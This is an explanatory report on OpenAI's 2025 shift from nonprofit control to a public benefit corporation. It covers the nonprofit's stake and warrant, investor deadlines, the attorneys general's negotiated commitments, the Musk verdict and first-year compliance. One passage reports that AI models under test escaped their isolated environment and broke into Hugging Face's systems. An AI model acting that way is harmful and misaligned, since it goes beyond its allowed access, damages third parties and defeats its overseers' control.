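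The new structure largely separates money from control. The nonprofit appoints the board through a special share, called Class N stock, not through its 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the nonprofit could sell its entire stake and still control the board. They belong to a coalition that opposed the restructuring, but their point supports the view that investors could have ordinary shares without taking control from the charity. However, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, and Not For Private Gain considered that this weakened the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's own shares make such a vote harder to win, so selling them would leave the directors it chose less secure.

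The nonprofit also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year.

Not For Private Gain described the warrant's target as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years and raised the concern that it would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed over caution. OpenAI, however, said the number of extra shares would depend on the price when the warrant expires after 15 years. If that is how the contract works, reaching the target early would earn the nonprofit nothing extra, although it would still benefit from a high price at the end. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" but did not give the number of shares. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) noted that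 without this number, investors could not calculate how much the warrant would dilute their holdings.

Whether the 26% stake is worth more than the old right to profits above the caps depends on the total of those caps, which OpenAI never disclosed. The table compares them using two invented totals. It leaves out the warrant, any new shares, and the nonprofit's small direct stake in the old company, which was reportedly about 2% in 2023.

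| Total profit paid out | Old right, if caps total $1 trillion | Old right, if caps total $4 trillion | 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | nothing | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old right becomes more valuable once total payouts exceed the combined caps by about 35%. That threshold is about $1.35 trillion if the caps total $1 trillion, and about $5.4 trillion if they total $4 trillion.

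Even someone who knew the caps would have to estimate the chance of such success. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, a 10% chance of $10 trillion in payouts would make the old right worth about $900 billion on average, before discounting for the wait. A 1% chance would make it worth $90 billion, less than the shares the nonprofit received. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had lost an enormous amount, but accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how much. The claim of an enormous loss depends on a fairly high chance of extraordinary profits, which OpenAI had often encouraged people to expect.

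A charity can also sell shares long before the company pays out any profit, an advantage the table does not show. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. But early access to money helps the public only if the charity uses it. In March 2026, the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, roughly half a percent of that stake.

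OpenAI wrote that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Aguilar and Bracy objected that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Both statements could be true, since advisers can advise a board on a deal without certifying its price.

### What the contracts would show

The most important missing document is the October 2024 agreement, because its investors never published even a summary of their condition. Its definition of a completed restructuring would show whether they had asked only for ordinary shares or also for a say over who chose the directors and what duties the directors owed. The SoftBank contract would show whether "recapitalization" meant something broader than the announcement suggested.

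Any amendments or waivers would be just as informative. If investors signed one soon after May 5, 2025, the new plan probably gave them less than the original terms required. If they signed nothing, nonprofit control was probably compatible with the original terms. Their old profit-sharing agreements would show the total of the caps, and the warrant the number of extra shares. With both figures, an outsider could at least calculate what the nonprofit gained or lost at each level of success.

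## Whether the deadlines influenced the attorneys general

The investors' deadlines also mattered to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, although neither had signed any of the contracts. Either could have sued to stop the restructuring, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have lasted past the end of 2025 and cost OpenAI part of SoftBank's money.

### The two reviews

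Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, the same month as the $6.6 billion round. She asked OpenAI's lawyers to let her office see the terms of any conversion before the company completed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). The article also mentioned the October 2024 clause, so the investors' right to a refund was public almost from the start of the review.

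Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to serve. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice took those people to be all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help her staff negotiate. Her spokesperson said the state rarely intervenes at this level and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025).

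The Markup (2025) reported in January that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted California Attorney General Bonta to examine what premium a for-profit OpenAI would have to pay. Weissman had put the premium at $30 billion or more. Not For Private Gain later cited press reports that valued the nonprofit's whole proposed stake at about the same amount.

Bonta certainly knew by May 2025 that funding depended on the restructuring, because OpenAI told him so in its letter, though the passage gave no date. Critics had described the conditions to both attorneys general a month earlier.

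The two offices had already changed the plan by then. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that people inside OpenAI saw the decision as a setback for Altman and his investors, but necessary to calm the opposition. The SoftBank condition, in force for five weeks, had not stopped the regulators from getting their largest concession.

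### The report about leaving California

In September 2025, the Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving the company out of California if the state obstructed the restructuring. SFist (2025) described the move as a "last-ditch" option, citing unnamed sources who said executives had raised it in case Bonta's investigation went badly and put the estimated $19 billion of funding at risk.

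OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). This does not contradict the Journal, because a company can discuss a move without planning one. In SFist's summary of the company's response, a spokesperson went further and denied that OpenAI was considering a move.

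Leaving California would have been a poor way to escape the regulators. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) notes that the state's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI would have had to move much more than its head office, and Jennings would still have had authority over a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. The threat, if anyone meant it as one, was mainly economic pressure on Bonta, who is an elected official. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit to California.

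Neither attorney general became noticeably gentler in public. That same month, they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports linking ChatGPT to suicides and violent delusions. According to Obsolete, they called the deaths unacceptable and said they would enforce the safety duties in OpenAI's charitable mission. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta later said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman about children's safety.

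Altman wrote on October 28 that two weeks earlier he had told Bonta OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued", as he said other companies did. Malik (2026), in *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*, relayed a report that Altman also said OpenAI would continue and expand its operations in California. Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, thought the promise conflicted with what executives had told the Journal. Altman may have wanted to withdraw a threat that was harming the company.

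The location of the headquarters then became the first item in California's agreement. OpenAI promised to keep both the nonprofit and the PBC based in the state and said that, "as a result of this agreement", it could now expand there. The promise is weaker than it looks because it is subject to the mission and to the directors' legal duties. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a move, but the office cannot veto it. Still, the two sides clearly discussed jobs and location.

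### How a deadline could help either side

SoftBank's deadline would have made even a justified lawsuit politically risky for Bonta. If he had sued in November 2025 and the case had still been open when the deadline passed, SoftBank's round could have shrunk by $10 billion to $20 billion before any judge decided whether he was right. He might have expected OpenAI to cut jobs or cancel projects, and voters to blame him for it.

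Some of that worry would have been legitimate. Bonta's job was to protect the nonprofit's assets, and nearly all of them were claims on OpenAI's business. If the company lost $20 billion of funding and fell behind its competitors, those claims would be worth less. So a regulator could take the deadline into account without putting investors ahead of the public.

But the deadline also gave the attorneys general leverage, since only OpenAI had to meet it. For example, if a new safety condition would have cost OpenAI $1 billion and a delay $10 billion, the company had good reason to accept the condition. Jennings and Bonta could have asked for more as the end of the year approached.

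This works only if the company believes the regulator would let the deadline pass. If OpenAI thought Bonta was as afraid of damaging a large employer as it was of losing the money, it could have refused and waited for him to give in. The contracts cannot show who feared a failure more.

SoftBank could also have made the deadline less severe. Its published terms allowed an extension into early 2026 in some circumstances, and it clearly wanted to invest. Its board had approved the last $22.5 billion by October 25, provided that OpenAI completed the restructuring, according to *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment* (Muppidi, 2025).

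### What the two states obtained

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their memorandum on October 27, 2025. Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day, when OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Each attorney general agreed not to oppose the deal if OpenAI honored a list of commitments. That is a weaker position than finding that the deal served the mission.

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions. The number overstates the change somewhat, because several items restate what already applied, such as the nonprofit directors' duties under Delaware law. Three of the commitments matter most for control:

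- On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. If a new model would earn $500 million but posed a serious security risk, they could not count the $500 million as a reason to release it.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
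- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It must also approve any change to the PBC's mission and any sale of the company.

The following table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the result.

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
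| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it | Votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can veto safety and security decisions |
| What the attorneys general can supervise | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the 20 commitments |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
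| Nonprofit receives all profits above the caps | Yes | No | No |

The critics objected mainly that almost the same people sat on both boards. When the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. If those directors came to think mainly as company directors, the nonprofit's power to dismiss them would mean little, since they would have to dismiss themselves. The states gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who served only on its board, and required annual training for the others on their separate duties.

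The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the result was better than he had expected, and that the nonprofit directors' legal duty to the mission gave the attorneys general an ongoing way to enforce it.

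The safety committee's powers are also hard to judge from outside, because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the details, and OpenAI has not published that resolution.

### Signs of influence

Neither attorney general appears to have commented publicly on the investors' deadlines. California's memorandum and Delaware's announcement do not mention them. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a regulator who had given in to a deadline would have no reason to say so, and one who had used it as leverage might not either.

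The dates provide only slightly more evidence of whether the deadlines mattered. OpenAI completed the recapitalization 64 days before the end of 2025 and about a year before the October 2024 investors could have asked for their money back. Bonta's office signed only 17 days after OpenAI first gave formal notice of the transaction, but the two sides had been negotiating for months, and Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for more than a year. The attorneys general also did not determine the timing alone, because Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring and consented on October 28.

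The regulators and OpenAI settled two months before the December deadline, which suggests that neither side used it to put as much pressure on the other as it could. To get more concessions, the regulators might have held out until December, and OpenAI might have let the talks run late to pressure them into agreeing. But OpenAI also needed time to complete the SoftBank transaction, and the regulators may have known that.

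Jennings had no OpenAI headquarters in Delaware to lose, yet she accepted nearly the same protections as Bonta. If fear for local jobs had made him accept much weaker terms, she might have held out for better ones. But the two offices worked together, so her decision is not independent evidence.

Lovely saw the outcome as political. Legal experts had repeatedly told him that the law should have required OpenAI to prove the restructuring would advance its mission. In his view, two elected officials had the power to stop one of the world's most powerful companies and chose not to. He also thought OpenAI's "aggressive deadlines" had reinforced its claim that it could not raise money any other way.

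He may be right that the attorneys general accepted less than the law allowed them to demand, but that does not show that the deadlines were the reason. They may also have doubted that they would win in court, or concluded that a safety veto they could enforce was worth more than broader control that the nonprofit had seldom visibly used.

If haste harmed the public, it most likely did so through the financial terms the nonprofit received. Moelis advised Jennings on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, but her office's announcement gave no valuation. Bonta agreed not to object after relying on information from OpenAI, including that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. More time might have allowed both offices to publish an estimate of what the profit caps were worth, though nothing in the agreements suggests that either had planned to.

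SoftBank paid its final $22.5 billion on December 26. Other investors had wanted to put in more than their planned $10 billion and contributed $11 billion, which raised the round to $41 billion. SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI.

### The Musk verdict

The court dismissed Musk's lawsuit because he sued too late, without deciding whether the restructuring was proper. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found on May 18, 2026, that he had missed the three-year limit for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported.

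OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" rather than technical, according to the Daily Journal. He said it meant Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Even if he is right, the jurors judged the timing of Musk's lawsuit and did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged the charity.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. No appeal ruling appears to have followed. The verdict also did not prevent the attorneys general from acting. Bonta's office had reserved all its rights in the memorandum, and in July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the office had confirmed to them that it was still investigating OpenAI.

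### Compliance in the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed all 20 commitments. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant" and one as partly met. The other three were uncertain or not yet due.

The best evidence that the nonprofit's powers are real came from Kolter, who testified in the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. It had caused other delays by asking for more information, and he said nobody at the company had pushed back. This partly answers Weissman's complaint that the nonprofit never imposed anything on the business, although OpenAI has not said when the delays happened or what worried the committee.

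Critics counter by citing a serious security failure. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but had advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

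Not For Private Gain argued that the incident raised doubts about whether the PBC was putting safety first, as its charter requires. The question is fair, but the failure does not show that directors broke the rule against weighing profits in safety decisions, because staff can misjudge a danger without thinking about profits. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told Kolter's committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee its investigation, and in August the company announced new safeguards and slowed some of its training.

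The critics' more ordinary complaints are easier to check. The nonprofit had no chief executive, and the critics found no sign that it had any staff to help the committee oversee the company. It had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on its own board, and had not yet done so. OpenAI's first annual public report on its mission was due at about the same time, and Not For Private Gain wanted it to explain what the committee had done and what OpenAI counted as a safety and security decision.

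### The nonprofit's voting stock in a public offering

By July 2026, OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public, and in August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. An offering of ordinary shares would not by itself affect the Class N stock through which the nonprofit appoints directors. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit keeps that power as long as it holds the stock, and only its own board can decide to give the stock up. Not For Private Gain still asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's rights would survive the offering.

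An offering could weaken the nonprofit's control indirectly, by making it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit holds 26%, about 90% of the remaining shares must vote for removal. Not For Private Gain estimated that a large fundraising in March 2026 might have reduced the nonprofit's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the required share to about 86%. Issuing new shares in a public offering would lower it further, and if the nonprofit sold all its ordinary shares, the requirement would fall to 67%.

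New investors could also ask for more control before buying, or offer less for the shares if they did not get it. The nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that ended its sole right to appoint directors. The state might then have time to go to court, but nothing in the memorandum gives Bonta a veto. The nonprofit's board would decide first. In September 2026 it had ten members, nine of whom were also directors of the PBC.
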